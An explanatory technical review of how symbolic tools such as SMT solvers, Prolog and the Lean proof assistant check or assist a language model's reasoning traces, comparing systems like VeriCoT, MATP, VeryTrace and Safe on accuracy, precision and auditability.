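# Checking a language model's reasoning afterwards with symbolic tools, or using the tools while it reasons: accuracy and auditability

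## Reasoning traces, symbolic tools and the places where a check can sit

Large language models usually write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer. The way a model produces text does not guarantee that each step follows from the ones before it. Researchers have therefore paired language models with symbolic tools, which are programs such as logic solvers and proof checkers that apply exact rules to formulas. A tool can test a trace once the model has finished it, test each step before the model writes the next, or work out the answer itself. The choice affects how many answers are correct, how much computation they take, and how much of the reasoning an outside person can recheck. All three approaches require translating ordinary language into a formal language, which a language model usually does.

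### Right answers from wrong steps

A reasoning trace does not look much like a textbook proof. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used language models to label every piece of 1,260 traces from five models, on competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics. They found deductions, but also plans, restatements, expressions of doubt, changes of course and assumptions made only to be refuted. One model, QwQ-32B, averaged about 456 pieces per competition problem. A checker must first identify which pieces are claims, because some, such as "Let me try the other case", are neither true nor false.

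Many of the false claims do no damage. In the models trained to write long traces, 79.6% of the wrong steps never fed into the final answer and another 6.0% fed into an answer that was right anyway. Only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. (A language model judged which steps were wrong, so the decimals deserve little weight.)

Stronger models on harder questions also reach right answers through false steps. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a false step. In eight of those the model repaired the error or made it while exploring, in seven the error was in a side remark, and in seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't change the answer. In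 the other two, the argument itself failed. One of these two questions asked how many eigenvalues (characteristic values of an equation) lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that the non-zero ones come in exactly equal pairs. The two values it treated as equal are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

In another kind of failure, the model states the crucial step without deriving it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions by a small Qwen model that reach the right result through a jump in reasoning that the human annotators could not follow.

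A repaired error in the reasoning doesn't matter to a reader who needs only the final number, but it could matter a good deal to someone who will reuse the argument, such as a lawyer applying it to the next client.

A second language model can check a reasoning trace for faults. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models in this role. Without the reference answer, their average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of faulty traces flagged and the share of clean traces passed) was 0.637, where guessing gives 0.5. The best, Fable 5, reached 0.844. The models' judgments also depended heavily on the reference answer they were given. When the researchers presented a trace's own wrong answer as the certified correct one, seven of the models flagged a share of faulty traces 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer. A symbolic tool avoids this problem because its verdict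 depends only on the formulas it receives.

Even if a logic solver checks the text of a reasoning trace perfectly, it cannot determine whether the trace reflects the computation behind the answer. Lee and colleagues compared the written links between steps with a measure of how strongly each step influenced later ones inside the model. The measure predicted the written links no better than picking the nearest steps did.

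### The tools

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a set of logical and arithmetic statements and looks for a way to make them all true. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) starts with a school puzzle: in 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. The solver returns "sat", for satisfiable, with Alice aged 18 and Bob aged 14. If no ages fitted, it would return "unsat". No general method can answer every question of this kind, so a solver may also stop without an answer. Z3 and cvc5 are two widely used SMT solvers.

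Logic programming languages such as Prolog answer a query by searching for a chain of facts and if-then rules that derives it. *SymDiag* (2026) uses Prolog as a checker, turning each reasoning step into a fragment of a program. Standard Prolog treats whatever it cannot derive as false, while an SMT solver leaves it undetermined. The two systems can therefore produce different verdicts when the translation omits a fact.

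A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs supplied by a person or a model. Lean, the proof assistant that matters most here, has a small core program called the kernel that only checks proofs. Lean also has automation for finding proofs, but the kernel must check everything the automation produces, so a bug in the automation cannot get an invalid proof accepted.

Computer algebra systems, such as the Python library SymPy, manipulate mathematical expressions exactly. To check that two expressions are equal, one can subtract the second from the first and see whether the difference simplifies to zero. This method suits calculations better than arguments, and it can miss exceptions. For example, a system may simplify x²/x to x without reporting that x²/x is undefined at x = 0.

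A program interpreter, usually Python's, runs code. It does arithmetic and long searches reliably, but its output is only as good as the program.

### Entailment and the refutation test

Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true whenever all the premises are. A solver tests this by searching for a counterexample, since there may be infinitely many situations in which the premises hold, too many to check one by one. It adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and checks whether they can all be true at once. Any situation that makes them all true is a counterexample, because the premises are true in it and the conclusion is false. Premises P therefore entail a conclusion q exactly when P together with not-q is unsatisfiable, meaning that no such situation exists.

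Take a three-line puzzle. The doctor drinks coffee. Adam drinks tea. So Adam is not the doctor. For the solver this becomes:

1. drink(doctor) = coffee
2. drink(Adam) = tea
3. coffee ≠ tea
4. Adam = doctor

Line 4 is the negation of the conclusion. If it is true, Adam and the doctor are the same person, so drink(Adam) and drink(doctor) are the same drink. That drink is coffee by line 1 and tea by line 2, so coffee and tea are the same thing, which contradicts line 3. The four lines therefore cannot all be true, so the conclusion follows from the first three.

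This proof uses two assumptions that the puzzle doesn't state. The first is line 3. The second is that everybody has exactly one drink, which follows from writing "drink" as a function, because a function in an SMT solver returns exactly one value for each input, as Barrett and colleagues explain. If the translator had written a relation instead, such as drinks(Adam, tea), Adam could drink both, all the lines could be true together, and the solver would reject a step that most readers accept. The right translation depends on what the puzzle's author meant, and the solver has no information about that.

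If the premises contradict each other, every conclusion passes the test, because the premises can never all be true, with or without not-q. Careful checkers therefore also test the premises for consistency, as *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does.

A step that fails the test may be false or merely unsupported. Running the solver again with q in place of not-q shows whether the premises contradict the step, which they do if they and q cannot be true together. The two cases are easy to confuse. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Charlie, born in 2005, who qualifies for a benefit in 2023 because he is under 21 and lives with a parent. A trace with the step "Charlie is at most 15" would still reach the right answer. The paper's premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year makes Charlie at most 18. He could still be 14,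 so a solver with only that premise would find the step unsupported, although Feng and colleagues write that the premise contradicts it.

### One puzzle, three arrangements

Suppose someone gives a model a puzzle and asks whether Adam is the doctor. The model writes: "The doctor drinks coffee. Adam drinks tea. Adam must be the nurse. So Adam is not the doctor." The answer is right, but the third sentence is unsupported because the puzzle never mentions a nurse.

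In post-hoc checking, the design VeriCoT uses, the solver receives a translation of the puzzle and the whole trace, including the answer. The first two steps pass because they repeat the premises. The nurse step fails because nothing rules out Adam being a plumber. The last step passes because it follows from the premises without the nurse step. The solver outputs only a list of verdicts, so a further rule has to determine whether to withhold the answer, ask for a rewrite, or show the user the trace with the nurse step marked.

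In step-by-step checking during generation, the solver tests each step as the model produces it. The solver receives the premises, the steps accepted so far and one candidate step, but not the answer, which does not exist yet. When the nurse step fails, the model gets a report of the failure and tries again, perhaps with "Adam does not drink coffee", which passes and leads properly to the conclusion. The solver can therefore change the rest of the argument and, as a result, the answer. Hu and colleagues, whose LogicTrack system works like this, argue that a late check lets an early error spread into later steps, and that a user may have acted on the reasoning before the result arrives. However, if all the permitted rewrites of a step fail, LogicTrack accepts the best-scoring candidate anyway.

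In the third arrangement, the model hands the problem to the solver. This is the simplest form of integrated tool use, in which a tool's output shapes the answer. The model translates the puzzle and the question but writes no argument for the tool to check. The solver receives lines 1 to 4 and returns "unsat", and the model reports that Adam is not the doctor. The nurse is never mentioned. The solver determines the answer, but it cannot correct a bad translation because it has no access to the original wording.

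Larger problems work the same way. Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, shows a session in which a user asks for the shortest round trip through Austria's nine provincial capitals. The model writes the problem in MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints, and calls a solver, which returns a tour of 1,564 km and confirms that no shorter one exists. A model can also call a tool many times in one session, using each result to determine its next step.

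How much the model has to get right depends on the formal language. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) had models formalise scheduling and logic-grid problems, which consist of variables, the values each may take, and constraints on them. With Z3 the model mainly has to state these, because the solver does the search, whereas in plain Python the model must also write the search procedure.

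### Measures

Published results use different names for much the same quantities. The later sections use these:

- Answer accuracy is the share of questions with a right final answer, whatever the trace looks like.
- Pass rate is the share of traces that the checker accepts.
- Precision is the share of accepted traces whose final answer is right.
- Verified correct rate is pass rate times precision: the share of all questions for which the answer is right and the checker accepts the trace. Hu and colleagues call it "verified utility".
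- The share of unverified steps is the fraction of a trace's steps that the checker did not confirm, averaged over traces.

VeriCoT's results on ProofWriter, a set of artificial logic puzzles, show how the first four measures are related. The pass rate was 45.2% and precision was 94.1%, which gives a verified correct rate of 42.5%. Answer accuracy was 75.8%, so for about a third of all questions the model had the right answer but the checker did not accept its trace. Roughly six in ten rejected traces ended in a right answer, so rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

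High precision alone can make a checker look better than it is. A version of VeriCoT without the search for unstated premises had a precision of 100% on the same puzzles, but it accepted only 3.3% of the traces. Precision is also based on right answers rather than valid steps, so an accepted trace counts as a success if it reaches the right answer despite an invalid step.

"Unverified" also covers different cases. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 39 human-written steps that had failed an entailment check. Twenty-one failed because of reasoning errors, 11 because of translation errors, and 7 because of mistakes in the dataset's own formulas. An answer with no steps may also count as wholly unverified. Qwen2.5-7B has a 100% unverified share on one of Hu and colleagues' benchmarks because it answered without writing any reasoning.

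When a solver handles the whole problem, there may be no trace to accept or reject, so pass rate and the share of unverified steps do not apply. Comparisons across all the arrangements therefore have to use answer accuracy, cost and auditability.

### Auditability

Auditability here means how much an outsider can recheck without trusting the model. It is separate from accuracy, since a model could be right 99% of the time and leave nothing to inspect, or give a badly wrong answer with a complete record.

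There are three links to recheck between the user's question and the answer the user reads. The first is the translation of the question into a formula. In the puzzle, the outsider has to ask whether "drink" should be a function and whether line 3 belongs there. A correct proof does not help with this check, which takes a person who can read both natural and formal language, or a second translation to compare with the first. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this limit in VeriCoT, which can prove that the formal version of a trace follows from the formal premises but cannot guarantee that the original wording or the premises are correct.

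The link from formula to verdict is the one that machines handle well. Anyone with the four lines can run them through another solver. Lean's manual describes a strict procedure for checking proofs from an untrusted source. The person checking writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and a program called comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves the same statement. Even then, the manual lists human error in the trusted statement among the remaining risks. It treats whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem means as separate questions.

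The last step is to translate the solver's result into words. For the puzzle this is trivial, as long as the reader remembers that "unsat" means Adam is not the doctor. In Szeider's Austrian session, the solver returned the tour as a list of numbers, 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 7, 4, 2, and the model turned it into Vienna, Eisenstadt, Graz and so on. If the model had swapped two cities in this step, the solver's proof of the shortest route would still be valid, but the traveller would have the wrong itinerary. A reader could catch the swap in a minute by checking the itinerary against the numbered list of cities, if that list was kept.

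## Checking a finished trace with a logic solver

The hard part of post-hoc checking is translating the trace into formulas. An early study, *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022), avoided this difficulty by using a program to generate logic puzzles from a very simple grammar. A typical puzzle states that every cat is a carnivore, that carnivores are not herbivorous and that Fae is a cat, then asks whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. Each prompt began with eight solved puzzles. The models imitated their style, so the program could use the same grammar to parse each new trace into formulas without a language model. If a sentence did not fit the grammar, the program counted it as an incorrect step.

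The strongest model in the study, a 2022 version of InstructGPT, mostly reasoned validly. Some puzzles were about invented creatures such as wumpuses, so general knowledge didn't help. On those that needed five deductions, about 93% of the model's steps followed from earlier ones by the single rule used in the solved examples, and about 6% were invalid. Saparov and He counted a proof as correct if any path of steps led from the premises to the conclusion, so even some correct proofs contained invalid steps.

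Most failed proofs first went wrong when the model took a valid step that didn't help the proof, such as concluding that Fae is a mammal when the question was about what Fae eats. The model often didn't return to a useful line of reasoning. A solver that tests only whether each step follows would accept the unhelpful step.

### How VeriCoT checks a trace

Ordinary questions have no grammar that a program can reverse, so later checkers use a language model as the translator. VeriCoT, the system that Feng and colleagues built, does this for tax law and biomedicine as well as for artificial puzzles. In their experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled the language and the Z3 solver handled the logic. VeriCoT keeps a list of established statements, empty at the start, and goes through the finished trace one step at a time:

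1. The language model translates the step into SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers.
2. Z3 tests whether the established statements contradict the step. If they do, VeriCoT records an error and moves on.
3. Z3 tests whether the established statements entail the step. If they do, the step joins the list.
4. If neither is the case, the language model proposes premises that would support the step, from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them and drops any that conflict with the list. Z3 then tests whether the remaining ones are enough.
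5. As an option, a language model judges whether each new premise is acceptable.

The trace passes only if every step does.

The translations have to use the same symbol for the same thing in every step, or the solver would treat "age" in one step and "years old" in the next as unrelated. VeriCoT therefore keeps a vocabulary and adds to it as it translates. In the example of Charlie's benefit, the first step adds entries for people, birth years and who lives with whom. The second step is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023", and the first attempt to translate it fails because the vocabulary has no entry for age. VeriCoT then uses another prompt to add a function for a person's age in a given year, and the next attempt succeeds. It allows up to three such rounds before giving up on a step.

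The same example shows where premises come from. When VeriCoT reaches the first step, that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, the list of premises is still empty, so it doesn't entail the step. The language model finds the supporting premise in the question, which is identical to the step. For the second step, the model supplies the common-sense premise that links ages to birth years. The third step is a rule that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. The source document's rule is more generous and covers children under 21. Anyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21, so the document's rule entails the one in the trace. The last step, that Charlie qualifies, then follows without any new premise.

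The reader is left with the trace and a short list of premises to accept: the facts about Charlie, the remark about ages and the rule in the document. This is convenient because a person can read those premises without knowing any logic.

Premise generation is also the weakest part of the design, because the language model writes the premises after reading the step they must support. The premise about Charlie's birth year repeated the step, which was harmless because the question contains that fact. But the model could also write a made-up premise that repeats a made-up step, and Z3 would accept the pair.

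The model judge is meant to catch this. It checks premises from a document against the source text and decides whether common-sense premises are reasonable in context. Depending on the dataset, it approved 87% to 96% of the document premises and 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones. These figures reflect a language model's judgments of premises that a language model wrote, so they don't show how often the premises are right. Such judges may be unreliable. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately corrupted the reasoning in mathematical solutions, and the share that model judges accepted barely changed. VeriCoT's judge may well do better, because assessing one premise at a time is easier.

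A premise can also be true and sufficient to support a step even if the model didn't use it to reach that step. *NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) tries to address this by first estimating which facts in the context the model relied on when it wrote each step. Its checker, which combines an SMT solver with a model judge, then tests whether the full context supports the step and, separately, whether the facts the model relied on support it. VeriCoT does only the first of these tests.

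### Three right answers that VeriCoT rejected

VeriCoT gives a failed step one of three labels. "Contradiction" means the established statements rule the step out. "Ungrounded" means VeriCoT found no adequate premises for it. "Untranslatable" means the translator could not express it in the supported part of SMT-LIB. Ungrounded steps are the most common failure. Feng and colleagues give one example of each, and the model's answer was correct in all three.

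The ungrounded example is a ProofWriter puzzle about whether the mouse visits the rabbit. The trace goes from "the mouse eats the tiger" to "the tiger visits the mouse" to "the mouse is big" to "the mouse visits the rabbit", all of which follows from the puzzle's rules. But the trace also includes the claim that there are no other eating relationships, which VeriCoT could not find support for.

The remark is false, since the puzzle also includes the sentence "The rabbit eats the dog." VeriCoT didn't label it a contradiction because it compares each step only with the statements already established, and no earlier step had needed that sentence. VeriCoT can therefore label a claim "ungrounded" even when the source contradicts it.

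In the contradiction example, the question is whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can be used to deliver drugs. The trace first includes the claim that the pores admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and later the claim that they admit large therapeutic molecules. These claims conflict because VeriCoT had added the common-sense premise that those large molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

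The source text already contains the conflict. One passage gives the limit of 1,000 daltons, and another describes channels made of one particular connexin as permeable to macromolecules. The model's rewritten trace keeps both claims, and Feng and colleagues report that it passes. The trace's printed formulas can all be true together only if no macromolecules exist. A biologist would rule that out, but a solver allows it unless a premise excludes it.

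The untranslatable example is about tax law. Alice paid Bob $3,200 for farm work, and the question is whether a section on agricultural labour applies. The model remarks in passing that there "might be jurisdictional implications" because Alice is an American employer. The conclusion did not depend on this remark, but VeriCoT could not write "might" as a formula, so the step failed, which made the whole trace fail.

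Of the three rejected steps, one was false, one was rejected because of a conflict in the source, and one because the model hedged. The published algorithm still adds an ungrounded step to the list of established statements, so later steps can build on it, but it does not add a contradictory or untranslatable step.

### How many errors VeriCoT catches

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on 400 ProofWriter puzzles, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ, and 367 tax-law questions from SARA. They compared it with three alternatives. The first is VeriCoT without premise generation. The second, the direct baseline, classifies and translates the steps together, and it requires steps that rest on documents or background knowledge only to be consistent, not entailed. The third, Explanation-Refiner, is an earlier system that repeatedly translates and revises an explanation, guided by a theorem prover.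 The table gives pass rate, then precision, in percent.

| Checker | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCoT | 45.2 / 94.1 | 25.3 / 84.3 | 15.2 / 87.0 |
| VeriCoT without premise generation | 3.3 / 100 | 2.9 / 57.1 | 0.6 / 50.0 |
| Direct baseline | 10.0 / 96.1 | 5.9 / 72.2 | 4.8 / 94.1 |
| Explanation-Refiner | 14.8 / 83.3 | 1.5 / 80.0 | 6.8 / 92.0 |

Answer accuracy for VeriCoT's traces was 75.8% on ProofWriter, 81.4% on BioASQ and 80.0% on SARA.

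Premise generation clearly accounts for most of VeriCoT's performance, because people and models leave out most of what their arguments depend on. On SARA, the version without premise generation accepted only about two of 367 traces, so its 50% precision means very little. The direct baseline and Explanation-Refiner both had higher precision than VeriCoT on SARA, but accepted only about 18 and 25 traces. VeriCoT is the best of the four for getting as many verified right answers as possible.

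On BioASQ, answers with accepted traces were correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for all answers. Trusting only the accepted traces would therefore improve accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points, and it would mean discarding three quarters of the answers.

We can calculate from the table how many errors the checker catches. Of every 100 ProofWriter traces, about 24.2 end in a wrong answer. VeriCoT accepts 45.2 of the 100, and 5.9% of those, or about 2.7, have wrong answers. It therefore rejects the other 21.5, or about 89% of the traces with wrong answers. We calculated the other figures below the same way, and none of these derived figures appears in the paper.

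| Derived rate | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer traces rejected | 89% | 79% | 90% |
| The same, if rejections were random | 55% | 75% | 85% |
| Right-answer traces rejected | 44% | 74% | 84% |

The second row matters because a checker that rejects nearly every trace will catch nearly every error by chance. On SARA, VeriCoT rejected 84.8% of traces, so rejecting traces at random at that rate would catch about 85% of the wrong answers.

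Going by these percentages and the sizes of the test sets, VeriCoT rejected about 86 of the 97 wrong-answer traces on ProofWriter, where random rejection would catch about 53. This difference is large and convincing. On BioASQ it rejected about 50 of 63, against 47 for random rejection, and on SARA about 66 of 73, against 62. Gaps of three or four traces could easily be luck. Feng and colleagues say that passing the check strongly predicts a right answer. Their results support this for the artificial puzzles but hardly at all for the biomedical and legal questions, the kind people would actually want checked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a current model might translate well enough to change these results.

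The third row isn't a false-alarm rate, because it counts every right-answer trace that VeriCoT rejected, including those with errors in their reasoning. The trace about the mouse is counted there, although VeriCoT was correct to reject it because it contained a false statement. Right answers reached through wrong steps are common in mathematics. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a set of 3,400 solutions in which annotators marked the wrong steps. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% in the part of the set where such errors were rarest, 32.2% for problems from OlympiadBench and 51.8% for problems from Omni-MATH. Nobody has published such labels for VeriCoT's traces. It rejected 44% of right-answer traces on ProofWriter, and some unknown share of those rejections was correct.

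The first row has a similar problem, because a trace with a wrong answer counts as caught if any step fails, even if the only failure is a harmless step containing "might" and the real mistake passes the check. The 89% is the share of wrong-answer traces in which VeriCoT flagged at least one step, and it may have found the actual error in fewer of them. A faulty translation can also hide an error from the solver, as a later section discusses. Only a comparison with labelled steps can separate these cases.

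### A comparison with human labels

Zheng, Li and colleagues made such a comparison in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) for a checker called MATP. MATP uses GPT-4o to translate a puzzle's premises, its conclusion and the whole trace into formulas in a single pass, then gives them to Vampire, an automated theorem prover. Vampire tests each step against the original premises and marks it true, false or unknown. Unlike VeriCoT, MATP never uses an earlier step to support a later one, so a mistake in one step cannot cause a later step to be marked true. MATP works on puzzles whose premises are all written down and has no procedure for supplying unstated ones.

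MATP then collects the steps it marked true and tests whether they are enough to settle the question. This separates a trace with a sound argument and an irrelevant false step from a trace whose argument has a gap, even when both reach the right answer. To test the classification, the researchers took 200 correct traces and altered three quarters of them by inserting a false step, removing key steps, or both. MATP classified 198 of the 200 correctly. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same task without a prover, classified between 72% and 90% correctly, depending on the class.

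Three of the authors labelled the steps in 600 real traces by ten models. The checker was scored by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three labels and then averages the labels equally. MATP scored 94.3% on puzzles much like those of Saparov and He, 91.2% on ProofWriter and 84.4% on FOLIO, whose puzzles people wrote in more natural English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, judging without a prover, scored between 38% and 61%. They often marked correct steps as false or unknown when the inference was implicit, and they confused "false" with "unknown".

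That is much better evidence for post-hoc checking than VeriCoT's table, but MATP relied on an answer key. Whenever the prover's verdict on the final question disagreed with the key, MATP discarded the translation and tried again, up to three attempts in all. This is reasonable for comparing models on a benchmark, but someone who wants to know whether an answer is right does not have the key and could not filter out bad translations this way. Bad translations were common on FOLIO, where the prover's verdict matched the key for only 70.9% of the translations that ran, compared with more than 99% on the two artificial sets.

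MATP's scores also vary widely around the averages. It scored only 52.2% on DeepSeek-R1's ProofWriter traces, probably because a good reasoner makes few false or unsupported steps, so one or two misjudged steps can sharply lower the score for a whole label. The results are therefore least informative about the strongest models, whose rare mistakes are the most important to find.

### SWRV: splitting the trace before checking it

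All these systems have to divide a trace into steps before checking it. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (Chen, Cao and Pan, 2025) describes SWRV, which treats this division as a separate task. A parser extracts the question's conditions, then splits the trace into statements, each paired with the evidence the trace gives for it. A verifier then decides whether the evidence supports each statement. The verifier can be a language model or Z3, which works on a translation by OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

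This is a narrower test than the one in VeriCoT. In one example, seven recruits have to join different branches of an army, and a condition of the puzzle puts recruit F in the engineers. The trace also concludes that F must be an engineer, but on the grounds that F and G cannot serve in the same branch. The verdict was "false" because the conclusion doesn't follow from that evidence. VeriCoT would presumably have found the condition in the question and passed the step. Which verdict is better depends on whether the user cares about the claim or the argument for it. The translation was also poor, because it reduced the evidence to the constant "True", so Z3 never received the part about G.

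SWRV's results were weak. The researchers used traces by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on questions from LogiQA, a set of logical reasoning problems. They scored the verdicts with an F1 measure that runs from 0 to 1:

| Verifier | Reasoning F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, parsing and verifying without special rules | 0.033 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.067 |
| Z3 | 0.078 |
| o3-mini-high | 0.124 |

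These scores cover the entire pipeline, so they don't show that Z3 was wrong nine times out of ten. A verdict counts only if the parser first extracted the right statement with the right evidence. The parser's F1 for those pairs was just 0.168, so most of the loss occurred before the solver ran. The scores also reward recognising steps that do follow, so unlike the figures derived for VeriCoT, they are not error-detection rates.

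Z3 was slightly better than the small model and clearly worse than o3-mini-high judging the steps directly. Chen and colleagues note that only about 72% of the Z3 runs succeeded, and they expect that with perfect translation Z3 could approach o3-mini-high. Simply dividing Z3's 0.078 by 0.72 gives 0.108, which is still below o3-mini-high's score. When the verifier cannot reach a conclusion, SWRV counts the step as correct, whereas VeriCoT fails any step it cannot translate. Under SWRV's default, worse translation could lower the failure rate, so a user of such a checker would need to know how many passes came from inconclusive checks.

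### VeryTrace: checking the calculations and auditing the rest

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates a trace into a small programming language rather than trying to put everything into logic. The language has four kinds of step. A "compute" step contains an expression that a program can recalculate, an "assume" step introduces something from the context, a "deduce" step draws an inference, and a "conclude" step gives the answer. The program tracks quantities such as a robot's position and tests them against the problem's constraints after every step. It also checks that no step relies on a later claim.

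For a "deduce" step, the translation must include the premises and a pattern of inference from a short list, which has a catch-all called direct deduction. A language model then audits whether the claim follows. VeryTrace doesn't use a logic solver for this, although the paper mentions SMT solvers as future work. Its symbolic part is therefore good at arithmetic and bookkeeping, but the system's judgments about meaning are only as reliable as the auditing model.

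VeryTrace also differs from VeriCoT in extracting its premises before the model sees the trace. One prompt takes the facts, assumptions and constraints from the question alone, which makes it harder to leave out a constraint that the trace violates. Compared with a version that reads the question and trace together, the separate reading raised final accuracy on competition mathematics and robot planning but lowered it slightly on questions about family relationships. The protection is only partial, because the published prompt for the next stage tells the translator to add any further assumptions that the trace uses. An unsupported assumption from the trace can therefore end up in the context that the auditor later uses to judge the trace.

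Zhong and colleagues tested the checker alone on the grade-school mathematics part of *ProcessBench*, which has labels for faulty steps. VeryTrace caught 90.3% of the faulty solutions and wrongly rejected 11.4% of those that annotators considered sound. These figures are not directly comparable with VeriCoT's 89% and 44% on ProofWriter, because the 44% includes an unknown number of traces with real errors. The problems were also about as favourable to VeryTrace as they could be, since grade-school solutions consist largely of short calculations that a program can redo.

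The program does much less of the checking on other material. The share of "compute" checks that ran mechanically was 80.7% on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and between 62% and 71% on the planning tasks. It was 2.8% on the family questions, leaving nearly all the checking to the auditing model.

The main experiments measured answer accuracy after the model had up to five chances to repair a rejected trace. The cleanest comparison is for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, because it also did the translating and auditing. For the weaker models, some of the benefit may have come from a stronger model checking their work.

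| Method | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | Family relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking alone | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| With Chain-of-Verification | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| With VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

Chain-of-Verification has the model write questions to check its own draft, without a symbolic tool. It did as well as VeryTrace on the family questions, which require little calculation. VeryTrace's large gain was in planning, where a program can track the robot's position exactly. On AIME, VeryTrace led by only one problem out of 30.

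In another experiment, the researchers kept VeryTrace's format but replaced all its symbolic checks of calculations and constraints with model audits. Accuracy on AIME fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, a difference of two problems. Across 300 planning tasks, the number solved fell from 271 to 260, with the losses on the medium and large maps. Most of VeryTrace's improvement in planning therefore remained without the symbolic checks. The strict trace format and the model's piece-by-piece inspection seem to have contributed more to the gain than exact calculation did.

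## Checking mathematical steps in a proof assistant

VeryTrace can redo a calculation, but it relies on a language model to judge most other inferences. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check both, but only if a model states each step in Lean and then finds a proof that the kernel accepts.

### From a sentence to a theorem

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, give a simple example. A shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and a model's solution ends with the claim that the original price was $36. The translator turns this step into a theorem about two numbers:

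- Premise: sale_price = 14.40
- Premise: sale_price = 0.4 × original_price
- Goal: original_price = 36

The premises come from the question and the earlier lines of the solution, and the goal is the new line. The translator leaves the proof blank, and an automatic prover, another language model trained to write Lean proofs, fills it in. Here the proof takes three lines, which substitute the sale price and solve the equation.

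The proof shows that 14.40 divided by 0.4 is 36. Lean did not check that a 60% discount leaves 40% of the price, because the translator made that inference a premise, and Lean accepts premises without proof. If the translator had written 0.6 by mistake, the theorem would have been false even though the original step was right.

An SMT solver can often return a counterexample to a false step, whereas a prover of this kind just runs out of attempts. The step may be false, but the translation could also be wrong or lack a premise, or the theorem could be true but too hard for the prover. Liu and colleagues cite a version of DeepSeek-Prover that made more than 100,000 attempts per theorem and still proved only 60.2% of miniF2F, a set of school, competition and undergraduate problems, and 3.4% of a harder set at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Single steps are much easier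 than whole problems, but the prover still has to prove a theorem's negation to show that the theorem is false.

### How Safe scores a solution

*Don't Trust: Verify* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) earlier used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify language models' quantitative reasoning. Safe checks steps one at a time in Lean and uses the results to choose among several solutions to the same problem.

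The model under test answers each problem five times, and a language model splits each solution into steps. For each step, GPT-4o either writes a Lean theorem or decides that no check is necessary, although its prompt requires a check of every numerical operation. It has up to three attempts to write a theorem with valid syntax. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 then has up to 16 attempts at a proof. Each step ends in one of four states:

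- no check needed
- translation failed
- translated and proved
- translated but not proved

There is no state for "false", because Safe never tries to prove the negation.

A rule that accepts a solution only if every translated step has a Lean proof would reject too many solutions. When Liu and colleagues ran the system on Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 training problems, the prover proved 81.2% of the 30,809 translated steps. If steps were proved independently at that rate, a ten-step solution would have only about a 12% chance of having every step proved.

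Safe instead gives the sequence of states, without the mathematics, to a tiny neural network, which outputs a score between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues trained the network on solutions whose final answers they could mark as right or wrong. Safe then multiplies this score, with a weighting, by the score from a process reward model, a language model trained to estimate how likely each step is to lead to the right answer. Safe selects the solution with the highest result.

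The states are a noisy signal. Of the steps the prover proved, 56.7% were in solutions with a right answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps it failed to prove. A solution can contain plenty of correct arithmetic and still go wrong elsewhere. The translations were also imperfect, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, rated 18.6% of the theorems a poor match for the original step.

The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Shepherd is the process reward model that did best on this set.

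| Model | One attempt | Shepherd picks from five | Formal score picks from five | Safe picks from five | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 58.1 | 55.1 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.1 | 34.7 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 87.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 40.8 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 62.6 |

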